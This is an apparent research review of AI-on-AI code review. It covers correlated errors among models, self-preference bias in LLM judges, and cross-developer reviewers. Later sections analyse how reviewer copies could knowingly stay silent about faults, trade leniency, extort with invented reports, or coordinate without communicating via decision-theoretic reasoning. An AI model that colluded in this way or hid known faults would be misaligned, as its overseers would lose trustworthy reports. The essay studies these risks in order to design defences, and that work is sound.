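*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that missed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so someone able to recognise a correct answer could have done far better than the vote.

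A company can at least estimate the loss in advance. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models on tasks with two possible verdicts. They used half of the items to estimate how the models' errors depended on each other, then predicted how committees would perform on the other half. These predictions accounted for 96.7% of the variation in the committees' losses, compared with 84.0% for predictions that assumed independent errors.

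### Leading models of 2026

Most of the models in these studies are now old, and newer ones may make more correlated errors, since similarity rises with accuracy. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that pick the better of two answers. On 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, the three were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Five small open-weight models were right 66% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

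On 300 pairs from a test of whether answers are safe, the errors of the three leading models had a correlation of 0.60. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average individual model.

The estimates are uncertain because accurate judges make few errors. On RewardBench each judge made about 32 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.42 to 0.68. Mistakes in the test's labels could also explain part of the result. If 3% of the pairs were labeled with the wrong answer as better, every good judge would appear to err on them. Judges that were 92% accurate and otherwise independent would then show a correlation of about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation among their open-weight judges, but those judges make so many real errors that a few false ones have little effect.

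A weaker model may therefore be a more useful second reviewer than another leading one. The errors of leading and open-weight judges had a correlation of only about 0.07. The reported averages imply that two of the three leading judges would both be wrong on about 4.8% of pairs, while one of them and an open-weight judge would both be wrong on about 3.6%. The weaker judge would catch more of the leading judge's errors, but the two would disagree on about 35% of pairs, compared with 6.5% for two leading judges, and someone would have to settle each disagreement.

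In a vote, the weaker judges' errors can outweigh this advantage. A mixed panel of six leading and five open-weight judges was worth 3.8 effective votes on RewardBench, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

### Errors that one model repeats

A common way to look for errors with copies of one model is to ask the same question several times and distrust the answer if the replies differ. This fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, which Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They drew 15 random samples for each question and counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors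 or slightly more.

Tan and colleagues then tested a detector that measures how much the samples differ in meaning. For one Llama model on science questions, it rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 88% of the time when the errors varied between samples. For self-consistent errors, it did so 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

A different model can expose many of these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This is compatible with the 60% agreement on Helm because that figure covers only questions that both models missed, while the 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the much larger Llama model could answer. The 9.6% comes from one pair of models, so other pairs may overlap more.

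Like the nine copies in the earlier example, real copies can agree on a wrong answer without influencing each other. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a model that has fixed preferences among the answers to each question and draws every sample independently. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement when the majority was wrong. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% of that agreement on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. The GPT-4.1 samples came from an earlier collection with unrecorded settings, and differences between runs could account for the rest.

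*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares a vote of 64 samples from one model with a single sample on hard science questions. The two small models it tested did worse with the vote on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions, as Althoubi (2026) reports in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Larger models can have the same problem. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote of three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4 on questions about videos, while a single run scored 78.5. The runs often misread a scene in the same way.

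*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an attempt to make copies' errors less correlated by giving each copy different instructions. The copies were told to solve competition mathematics by different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, but correlated errors remained a problem.

Althoubi tested whether a model's errors become more alike when it reasons before answering. Two Qwen3 models allow a clean test because users can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. For both models, on all five sets of questions, two wrong answers sampled from the same model matched more often with reasoning on. On a ten-option test, the smaller model's match rate rose from about 60% to about 75%.

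Reasoning also made errors rarer. The average share of problems that the model got right in fewer than half of its samples fell from 37% to 14%. On the main mathematics test, voting corrected about a quarter of the errors both with and without reasoning. Reasoning thus leaves the company with fewer errors, but two copies that err on the same problem are less likely to reveal it by disagreeing.

### What results on different models imply for copies

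Copies that receive the same prompt have the same chance of error on each item. If they draw their answers independently, the correlation between their errors equals the variance of that chance across items, divided by p(1−p), where p is its average. For two different models, the covariance between their chances of error replaces the variance. When each model's chances are divided by the standard deviation of its errors, this covariance can't exceed the average of the two variances, so the correlation between two different models can't exceed the average of the correlations among copies of each.

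Results for different models set a lower limit on the correlation between copies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench. If that estimate is right, copies of these models must have an average correlation of at least 0.56 on the same test, and any number of copies of a model at that level would be worth at most 1.8 independent votes.

The limit holds only if copies of a model draw their answers to a given question independently. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, using 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. Apart from the error a model tended to make on a question, the errors of its copies were almost uncorrelated, so the copies behaved like independent draws.

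Across questions, though, copies erred together much more than different models did. The table also includes the closest comparison from Hossain and colleagues, of two judges trained from the same base model by the same method, with only the random seed changed.

| Task | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| General estimation questions | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Science Olympiad estimation questions | 0.89 | 0.56 |
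| Counting objects in containers (15 questions) | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Choosing the better answer (judges differing in seed) | 0.36–0.39 | 0.24 |

The judges in the last row are not exact copies, which may lower their correlation. Small judges are also often unsure, and the more a model's verdict on an item varies between samples, the less its copies' errors correlate. A confident model gives nearly the same verdict each time, so its copies' errors have a correlation close to 1.

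With a correlation of 0.91, even a large group of copies is worth only about 1.1 independent votes. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that averaging the estimates of thirty copies reduced the typical error by 1.7%. If the copies had guessed too high as often as too low on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by at least 74%. Discussion brought the copies' estimates much closer together but did not reduce their shared error. Groups of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than groups of copies of the same models, but no mixed group beat the most accurate model.

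These are mostly short questions that every copy receives in the same form. In code review, the author and the reviewer have different tasks and often different evidence, so their errors could be less correlated, and the lower limit no longer applies.

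## What happens when a model reviews its own model's work

When one copy of a model approves faulty code that another copy wrote, there are three likely explanations. The reviewer may have the same gap in its knowledge as the author, as with the false belief about the library function. It may judge the code more favorably because it resembles what the reviewer would have written. Or, if the review takes place in the conversation where the author wrote the code, the author's reasoning may influence the reviewer. All three can happen without deliberate leniency, which is a separate risk.

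A company can find out why a reviewer approved faulty code by changing one thing at a time. If the reviewer rejects the same code in a fresh conversation, the original conversation was the problem. If it approves its own model's faulty code but rejects equally faulty code from another model, it favours familiar text. If it approves the code in a fresh conversation no matter who wrote it, it probably lacks the knowledge to spot the fault. A fresh conversation is an easy fix for the first problem, but missing knowledge has to come from another model, a person or a test.

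### Whether models favour their own text

Much of the research on self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good ones from others, follows a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. They had models compare news summaries and found that models which were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, contrast this finding with an explanation that Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024. In that explanation, models acting as judges favour text they find predictable, including their own, whether or not they recognise it.

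But a judge that prefers its own answers may have written better ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by comparing a judge's verdicts on open-ended answers with the verdicts of three unrelated models. If the judge picks its own answer when the unrelated models prefer the other one, quality is unlikely to explain the choice.

A model might appear to prefer its own answers only because the questions are hard. It gives inferior answers mostly to questions it finds hard, and it will also find answers to those questions hard to judge, so it may guess and choose its own inferior answer about half the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. Wherever the judge's own answer was the worse of the two, they replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse, and had the judge compare that with the same alternative.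 Self-preference is then how much more likely the judge is to pick its own bad answer than the other model's.

In a rerun of the news summary experiment, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summary of CNN and Daily Mail articles 49% of the time, but it chose other models' inferior summaries 67% of the time, so the 49% does not by itself show a bias toward its own work. Over 37,448 comparisons on nine datasets, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured exceeded the control.

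The remaining preference for a model's own answers was often larger in bigger models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-72B was 19 percentage points more likely to pick its own wrong answer than another model's, compared with 3 points for the 3-billion-parameter version. The larger model's figure comes from only 50 questions.

These results don't make self-review safe, because a judge that picks the wrong answer half the time is a poor reviewer whatever the reason. They do suggest that the company needs a judge that knows the answers, since barring a judge from grading its own model's work will often achieve little if that judge accepts other models' mistakes just as readily.

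Chae and colleagues went further and removed the models' own wording altogether. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times over. The models then rated all 300 selections without knowing who had made them. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores, but mostly because some models made better selections and some judges were more generous. Once the researchers accounted for both, and left out two judges that mostly used two neighbouring scores, the average advantage models gave their own selections was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

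Labels had a clearer effect. A judge scored a selection 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it was attributed to another language model. It made no difference whether the label was true. A company can avoid this bias by not telling the reviewer who wrote the work. The blind result is harder to apply to code review, because a list of ready-made sentences lacks the phrasing and structure that might make a model's own code seem familiar.

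### Reviewing in the author's conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated the same code changes and other actions either in a fresh conversation or in the one where the model had produced them. They were often more lenient in the original conversation, particularly towards bad work.

When GPT-5 rated its own code changes in a fresh conversation, it scored a working change above a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated the code in the conversation where it had written it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single reply. More reasoning did not reliably remove the bias.

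Simply telling a model that it had written the code usually moved its rating by less than half a point out of ten. The labelling effect that Chae and colleagues found is similar in size, so the two results don't conflict. Khullar and colleagues call their effect weak because the conversation itself had a much larger effect.

The bias is also easy to overlook. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's changes in a conversation laid out as though Claude had written them, it still ranked them with 99% accuracy. A company that tests its reviewer on a fixed set of code the reviewer didn't write could therefore conclude that reviewing in the same conversation is harmless.

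A fresh conversation can only help with errors that the model can recognise. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this ability by placing the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message has the knowledge to correct its own reply but doesn't use it. Across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, the rate of successful correction was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. With that average reduction, a model that corrects 80% of the user's errors would correct about 28% of its own.

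All of those errors came from outside the model under test, which might never have made them. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same models saw these errors presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. In the remaining cases, the models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the error, or they may have had it and failed to apply it. Moving the review to a fresh conversation would have left most of these errors in place.

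In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested review in fresh conversations on longer pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Song then had five errors planted in each of these 30 artifacts. Claude reviewed each artifact in the conversation that produced it, a second time in that same conversation, and in a fresh conversation that contained only the artifact. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review finds with the share of its findings that match planted errors.

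The fresh review scored 28.6%, the first review in the original conversation 27.1%, and the second 21.7%. Only the fresh review's lead over the second review was statistically significant. Song had initially reported a significant lead over the first review too, but that result came from one of three runs. Song later excluded a run of same-conversation reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that saved the results.

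The small difference doesn't necessarily contradict Khullar and colleagues. Song's errors were planted in separate sessions after Claude had written the artifacts, so the original conversation contained no reasoning that supported them. A model might have more trouble spotting a bug in the original conversation if its own reasoning there had led to the bug.

### Adding a reviewer from another developer

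*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested cross-vendor review on the same 30 artifacts and 150 planted errors. The new reviewers were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each reviewed every artifact three times with the original request and three times without it. With the earlier Claude reviews, this made 900 sessions.

No single reviewer from another developer was significantly better than Claude in a fresh session. GPT-5.4 scored about 32%, compared with Claude's 28.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 24% to 27%. But GPT-5.4 and Claude found partly different errors. Together, one review by each found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%), a difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22).

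These figures come from one of the best pairs of runs. Across all the runs, every mixed pair found more of the errors (44.7% to 56.7%) than any pair of Claude reviews (30.0% to 42.7%).

GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a stronger reviewer rather than because it differed from Claude. Its review found 64 errors, while Claude's three reviews found 56, 37 and 29. Adding GPT-5.4's review to Claude's best one therefore brought in 29 new errors, while adding another Claude review brought in 8. If capability were the whole explanation, two GPT-5.4 reviews should do as well as the mixed pair, and they nearly did. On the 29 artifacts where this comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that was not significant.

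The two models also missed many of the same errors. If their reviews had been independent, they would have found about 96 errors between them, with about 24 found by both. The actual overlap was 35, which implies a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses. For the two Claude reviews, the correlation was 0.36 or 0.49, depending on which run supplied the second review. Using a model from a different developer lowered the correlation, but perhaps not by much.

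Which reviewer did best seemed to depend on the kind of work. On code, Claude scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 at most 37.2%. On tutorials, all the outside reviewers did better than Claude, with GPT-5.4 reaching 42.1% and Claude 24.5% in a fresh session. Song did not test these differences for significance. An outside reviewer's different knowledge can also mislead it. About 9% of the false alarms from GPT-5.4 and Gemini appeared to come from gaps or biases in their own training, most often when they claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist.

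The records also have problems. The Claude reviews survive only as structured summaries, without the model's raw output, so nobody can verify them. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working directory. Song has no record of which directory that was, so GPT-5.4 may have had access to the answer key, although none of its findings mention it. An automated matcher decided which findings counted by comparing them with descriptions in Korean. In Claude's best run, 20 of the 30 reviews were in English, so the matcher may have given Claude too little credit.

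Planted errors may also understate the value of using a different model. Claude probably planted them on instruction, so it did not believe they were correct. Tsui's results suggest that copies of a model would do much worse on that model's real mistakes. Song also checked an older collection of real errors, in answers by GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B. Pairing the answering model with Claude 3 Opus found only 0.5 percentage points more of these errors than two reviews by the answering model, which was not a detectable difference. All these models date from early 2024 or before, and the test recorded only whether a reviewer called an answer faulty, not which error it found.

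### What a reviewer can find without a specification

Having a capable model from another developer review the code makes shared errors less likely, but that reviewer still needs a specification of what the program should do. Zietsman (2026) argues that without one, an AI reviewer checks "code against itself, not against intent". Zietsman therefore recommends executable specifications, which describe a situation and the result the program must produce, and which software can run as tests.

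Zietsman tested this in three small experiments, each using five Python functions with one planted bug per function. Claude found every textbook bug, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, in all five attempts. Finding these bugs requires no specification because the right behaviour is common knowledge among programmers.

The next set of functions broke conventions from particular industries. Zietsman first removed comments that stated the conventions, since such a comment is itself a specification. Claude then found three of the bugs every time and a fourth in four of five attempts. It never found the last one, in a function that estimated interest rates between two known points by a method that bond markets don't use. In all five attempts, it raised a different concern and declared the code correct.

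In the final experiment, four AI tools reviewed five more functions of this kind. Amazon Q runs on a Claude model, so the tools represent only three model families. The table shows how often each tool found the bug in five attempts.

| Rule that the code breaks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When the gas industry's day begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
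| Which medical code can be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ship identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Calculation of an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel bug swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed it and stated the swapped times as the official rule in every attempt. Gemini found the bug every time without a specification. Zietsman's claim is therefore too strong, because a reviewer also compares code with what it learned about the world in training. A different model can catch a violation of a published rule if it learned the rule and the model that wrote the code did not. The medical coding rule is published too, but none of the four tools applied it. The tools cannot apply a rule that appears only in a company's private contract unless someone supplies it.

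The executable specifications caught every bug in all three experiments, but this is weak evidence of how well they would perform in practice. They were written to catch bugs that were already known, while a real team has to think of the right test without knowing the bug beforehand.

Giving the reviewer a description of the task is not enough either. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 scored almost the same with the original request as without it, and both Gemini models scored slightly lower with it. For instance, a request for a Docker tutorial is unlikely to include the facts that the tutorial gets wrong. Even when a written specification includes the rule, an AI reviewer can misapply it. Zietsman cites Jin and Chen, who found that models often rejected correct code as violating written requirements, and that more complex prompts made this worse.

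## Why copies might coordinate, and what would stop them

A reviewer can also notice a fault and approve the code anyway. In the login case, the reviewing copy might know that the library function returns local time and keep quiet so that the author's change goes through. The company gets the same clean report as from a reviewer that shared the author's mistake, but this reviewer already knows about the fault and needs a reason to report it. More capable models may reduce shared mistakes but make this problem worse, since a copy that notices more faults may also be better at working out when it would benefit from staying silent.

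Economists and decision theorists have studied when people in this position stay silent. Their models assume that each party wants something. For an AI instance, that could be a reward during training, or an outcome that training has led it to pursue, such as getting its code accepted. The models can show when staying silent would help an instance get what it wants, but only experiments can show whether real instances do so in those cases.

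### Side deals

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analysed a hierarchy with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. In his main example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. The factory owner knows only that the pieces have arrived and what the engineer reports. If nobody can make secret payments, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed wage, which removes any reason to lie, and cut the worker's pay when the engineer reports more faults.

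Secret payments ruin this arrangement. The worker loses money when the engineer reports a fault, while the engineer loses nothing by leaving it out, so even a small bribe makes both better off. Tirole concludes that the engineer's report becomes worthless and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer. A bribe can also be a favour. In Tirole's examples, workers avoid making trouble for a lenient foreman, and defence contractors give jobs to officials they have dealt with. A copy of a model could return the favour to a lenient reviewer by approving its work later.

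The owner can make bribery more expensive by paying for reports. Let L be what the author loses if the reviewer reports a fault, and w the reward the reviewer receives for reporting it. The author will pay at most L for silence. Later versions of the model assume that part of any side payment is wasted, because a favour is often worth less to the person who receives it than it costs the person who does it. If only a share k reaches the reviewer, silence can earn the reviewer at most kL. The reviewer therefore has no reason to accept a bribe if

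w ≥ kL

For example, if a report loses the author 100 points and 60% of whatever the author gives up for silence reaches the reviewer (k = 0.6), a reward of 60 points is enough to offset the offer. The company can either raise the reward or lower k by making favours harder to exchange. If engineers can confirm only half of the genuine faults that reviewers report, and the company rewards only confirmed ones, it has to double the reward to 120 points.

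Paying for reports may still not make the author careful, though Tirole's owner wants the inspection partly to make the worker careful. Suppose the worker and engineer agree beforehand to share the worker's penalty and the engineer's reward. If the two amounts are equal and no money is lost in sharing them, a faulty piece costs the pair nothing, and the worker has no reason to avoid making one. This lack of incentive matters less to a company that mainly wants to find bugs before the code goes live.

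The early models also assume that a supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it. An AI reviewer can describe a bug that does not exist, so rewarding unconfirmed reports would encourage false reports and let the reviewer demand favours by threatening to file them. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2022), in *Regulatory Mechanism Design with Extortionary Collusion*, allow for such extortion and find that the principal gains nothing by hiring a supervisor who starts with less bargaining power than the agent. An author instance that chooses, instructs and can replace its own reviewer probably has more bargaining power than the reviewer, which is a reason for the company to appoint the reviewer itself.

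A reviewer can also agree not to look for faults. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from an agreement to misreport what the supervisor found. In its model, the principal can ignore deals not to look if supervision is likely to produce information with little effort. Reading a code change takes an AI reviewer little effort, so deals to hide a known fault may be the greater concern. But a company would struggle to tell a reviewer that deliberately skimmed the code from one that read it and missed the bug.

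The company can make a deal harder to reach by giving the two sides different information. *Sweet Lemons* (von Negenborn and Pollrich, 2020) proves that a principal can eliminate the harm from collusion by designing the rules so that the supervisor or the agent knows something the other doesn't, which prevents them from agreeing on a side deal. In the paper's model, the principal then does as well as if the supervisor's observation were public, without paying the supervisor extra for it. This method disrupts bargaining, so it offers less protection against a reviewer that would stay silent without a deal.

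### When the reviewer already cares about the author

Suppose the reviewer counts each point the author loses as a loss of *a* points to itself, where *a* is between 0 and 1. If it reports a fault, it gains w but loses *a*L, so it will keep quiet without a bribe if w is less than *a*L. A bribe adds to the temptation only if k is greater than *a*, because the reviewer gains k points but loses *a* for each point the author pays. The company must therefore offer at least the larger of kL and *a*L to get an honest report.

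In the earlier example, where L is 100 and k is 0.6, a reviewer with an *a* of 0.8 needs a reward of 80 points rather than 60. Blocking every side payment would be enough to prevent this kind of collusion among strangers, but it would not reduce the 80 points this reviewer needs.

Whether copies care about each other in this sense depends on what training has led them to want. If each copy wants the highest reward for itself, the two have the same kind of goal but are still rivals, because one copy's reward is not the other's. If both want the change to go live, they want the same event, and the reviewer loses as much as the author by reporting a fault, so *a* is 1 and the company has to offer the full 100 points. If both want the company to have working code, the reviewer will report the fault without any reward. A shared goal therefore makes review less reliable only when it conflicts with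 the company's goal.

### When leniency is returned

Two reviewers who meet repeatedly can be lenient without making an explicit deal. Suppose two copies each find a fault in the other's code every round. A copy gains w when it reports a fault and loses L when its own fault is reported, so if both keep quiet, neither gains or loses anything. If one copy reports, it gains w in that round, but the other then reports its faults in every later round. Once both are reporting, each has a net loss of L − w per round if L is larger than w.

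Let δ be the chance that any round is followed by another. The expected number of later rounds is then δ/(1−δ). Keeping quiet is worthwhile if the immediate gain from reporting is less than the expected later losses:

w < δ(L − w)/(1 − δ), which simplifies to w < δL

The chance of another round thus plays the same role as k in a side deal. With a reward of 60 points and a loss of 100, mutual silence can last if the chance of another round is above 60%.

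Tirole similarly concludes from his model that long relationships make unwritten agreements easier to enforce. He suggests this is one reason organisations move supervisors between posts or hire outside consultants. Anonymous review at academic journals also makes such agreements harder to enforce, since referee and author deal with each other only once. A company can do something similar with AI reviewers by starting each review without memory of earlier ones and withholding the author's identity. The reviewer then can't tell who was lenient to it before, and nobody can reward or punish it later.

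The author must also recognise leniency before it can return it. Tirole notes that the agent knows the quality of its own effort, so it can tell whether the supervisor has kept an unwritten agreement, while the principal usually can't. An author that knowingly skipped a required test can tell too, but one that believes its time-zone code is correct can't distinguish a lenient approval from a sincere one. Returned leniency is therefore mainly a risk for faults the author already knows about.

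### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

Copies might also coordinate without memory, messages or any expectation of meeting again. Suppose two copies review each other's work once, at the same time, and each knows of a fault in the other's code. Each can be strict and report the fault, or lenient and not report it. The table shows what one copy receives for each combination, where higher numbers are better. Compared with mutual leniency, a copy gains 1 point by reporting a fault and loses 2 points if its own fault is reported.

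| | Other copy is lenient | Other copy is strict |
|---|---|---|
| This copy is lenient | 2 | 0 |
| This copy is strict | 3 | 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each copy earns one more point by being strict, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both are lenient than if both are strict. The company wants both to be strict.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, connected the prisoners' dilemma to Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle about prediction. In the puzzle, you can take or leave a visible thousand dollars. Either way, you keep a closed box, which contains a million dollars only if a predictor expected you to leave the thousand. Lewis argues that a good way to predict your choice is to put a replica of you in a replica of your situation and see what it does. A fellow prisoner who thinks like you can serve as that replica, even if an imperfect one. It does not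 matter which of you decides first, as long as neither choice affects the other.

Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected value when the choice itself counts as evidence about the outcome. Let m be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice as this one, whichever choice this one makes. Being lenient has an expected value of 2m, and being strict has one of m + 3(1−m), or 3 − 2m. Leniency is better when m exceeds 0.75.

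Lewis gives a general threshold of (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. Here r is w/L, or one half, so the threshold is 0.75. With prizes of a thousand and a million dollars, the threshold is only 0.5005, so even a poor replica would be enough.

Causal decision theory recommends the action that would cause the best outcome. One copy's choice has no effect on the other's, so being strict always gains an extra point, even if the two are certain to choose alike. Lewis accepts this reasoning and would take the thousand dollars however reliable the predictor. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right, but for a company it matters more how its model reasons, which may depend on its training.

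Copies that often behave alike may still have no evidential reason to coordinate. Suppose an instance already knows that its model is lenient in 90% of such cases, and that each copy draws its answer separately. Its own choice is then no evidence about the other copy's, which has a 90% chance of being lenient either way. Being lenient has an expected value of 1.8, and being strict 2.8. Lewis accounts for this by averaging the chance of a match if the instance is lenient and the chance if it is strict. Here these are 90% and 10%, which average 50%.

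The answer changes if the instance doesn't know how its model tends to behave. Suppose it thinks the model is equally likely to be lenient 95% of the time or strict 95% of the time. Its own choice is then strong evidence of which is true, and the probability of a match rises to about 90%, well above the threshold. Evidential reasoning favours leniency only while the instance can still learn something about its model from its own choice.

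### Authors and reviewers face different choices

This argument requires both instances to face the same decision, as in Lewis's replica case, but in ordinary review they face different ones. An author decides how to write the code, and after the author has finished, a reviewer decides whether to report a fault in it. With the payoffs above, the reviewer loses 1 point by keeping quiet, and the author has no matching choice that could benefit the reviewer. Under either theory, an instance that cares only about its own result and has no work of its own under review should therefore report the fault.

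The symmetry returns if copies choose a policy for both roles before they know which one they will have. Suppose each copy is equally likely to be the author of faulty work or its reviewer. If everyone reviews strictly, a copy loses 2 points half the time and gains 1 point half the time, an average loss of half a point. If everyone is lenient, nobody gains or loses. A copy that expects others to choose the same policy would therefore prefer leniency, but it would have to stay lenient after learning that it is the reviewer.

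Anthropic asks Claude to treat its responses as policies, which could make such reasoning more familiar to the model, though the passage is about requests from users, not deals between copies. The same reasoning would support strict review if the model wants the company to have working code. It becomes dangerous when the model also has a goal that faulty approvals would advance.

### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

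Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that developers can readily prevent AI systems that answer questions, even superintelligent ones, from joining forces against their human overseers. People who worry about advanced AI often assume that many powerful systems would do this. Drexler reprinted the argument in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He proposes having several different systems suggest answers and several others criticise them, so that any one critic could expose a deception. The whole can then be reliable without every part being trustworthy.

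Drexler lists six conditions that tend to disrupt collusion. The table compares them with a panel of copies that review code.

| Condition that disrupts collusion | Copies that review code |
|---|---|
| Large numbers of actors | Easy to arrange, but the copies may all decide alike |
| Sensitivity to defectors: collusion fails unless complete | Met if one confirmed report blocks a change, but not under majority voting |
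| Diversity of actors, such as different histories or adversarial objectives | Their training is the same, though the company can give them opposed tasks |
| Constrained communication | The company can keep reviews separate |
| Single-move decisions and limited observability | The company can start each review without memory and hide other verdicts |
| Lack of shared knowledge of strategically relevant circumstances | The company can withhold facts, but each copy can use its own reasoning to predict the others |

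Copies clearly fail the diversity condition, and this weakens some of the other conditions. Drexler counts on large numbers because somebody in a large group is likely to break ranks. If nine reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of reporting a fault they notice, at least one will report it 61% of the time. But if training has given nine copies the same firm policy of silence, adding nine more will hardly change the result. Limits on communication are also less effective when a copy can predict what another will do by considering what it would do itself.

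One objection to Drexler's argument is that systems much more intelligent than their overseers would find a way to cooperate if they all stood to gain. To do so without communicating, they would need to predict each other well. Copies of one model are more likely to manage this than the diverse systems Drexler has in mind, so even someone who accepts his argument should be less confident in it when the AI critics are all copies.

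The conditions the company controls can still help, and Drexler points out that meeting them often has other practical advantages. For example, separate components are less likely to depend on each other in unwanted ways, and a fixed model that starts fresh on each problem gives more stable results.

### Paying copies to expose each other

Adversarial objectives are the part of Drexler's diversity condition that copies can most easily meet. The company could make a reviewer's reward for a confirmed fault equal to the author's loss from the report, so that w = L in the notation above. No side payment could then leave both parties better off, and returning favours would bring no net gain. Lewis's threshold would rise to 1, so even a perfect match between copies would not make leniency the better choice. A reviewer that cared about the author's result as much as its own would lose nothing by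 reporting.

Debate creates this balance by having two copies argue for opposite conclusions before a judge, with one copy's win being the other's loss. In the login case, one copy could defend the change while the other attacked it, and an engineer would decide between them. The attacker has a reason to reveal a bug, and the defender has a reason to show that a claimed bug isn't real. This gives some protection against the invented faults that a simple bounty would encourage, as long as the engineer can follow the dispute. Debate requires only that each copy want to win, even if neither is generous or honest by nature.

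One objection to setting copies against each other in a contest is that they may not want to win. Reward during training strengthens the behaviour that earned it, but this doesn't mean that the model values reward itself. In ordinary use, a company may only be able to offer a promise in the prompt, which the model may ignore or disbelieve. Even if the prizes are zero-sum, two copies may both care more about something outside the contest. If both want the change to go live and value that at 150 points, the attacker won't expose the bug for a prize of 100.

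A company could instead train the model through many debates, so that it attacks an opponent's errors out of habit rather than in response to an offer. This would work only if the habit carried over to cases unlike those in training. The company would also need to avoid rewarding pairs of copies for joint results, such as the number of changes approved, since that could teach them to overlook each other's errors.

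The other objection is that neither copy can expose a false belief they share, even if both want to win. With the library bug, the attacker may criticise the variable names, the missing tests and the length of the timeout without mentioning the time zone. The engineer hears a vigorous argument and may trust the code more as a result, even though both sides took the false belief for granted.

Opposed incentives can still help when the missing knowledge is available. A copy that has to find a fault has more reason to read the library's documentation or run the program than one that only has to give an opinion, and either step could correct the false belief. But if that copy has no such evidence and no reason to doubt what it learned in training, a larger reward will only make it press other objections harder.

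## What has been observed when instances can cooperate

Two AI agents that check each other's work can come to approve it without evidence, even if neither intends to. Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang found this in 2026 when they had pairs of agents work together for ten rounds. Luo, Fu and colleagues described the experiment in detail in *PROVE* (2026) and reran it with one of the original models.

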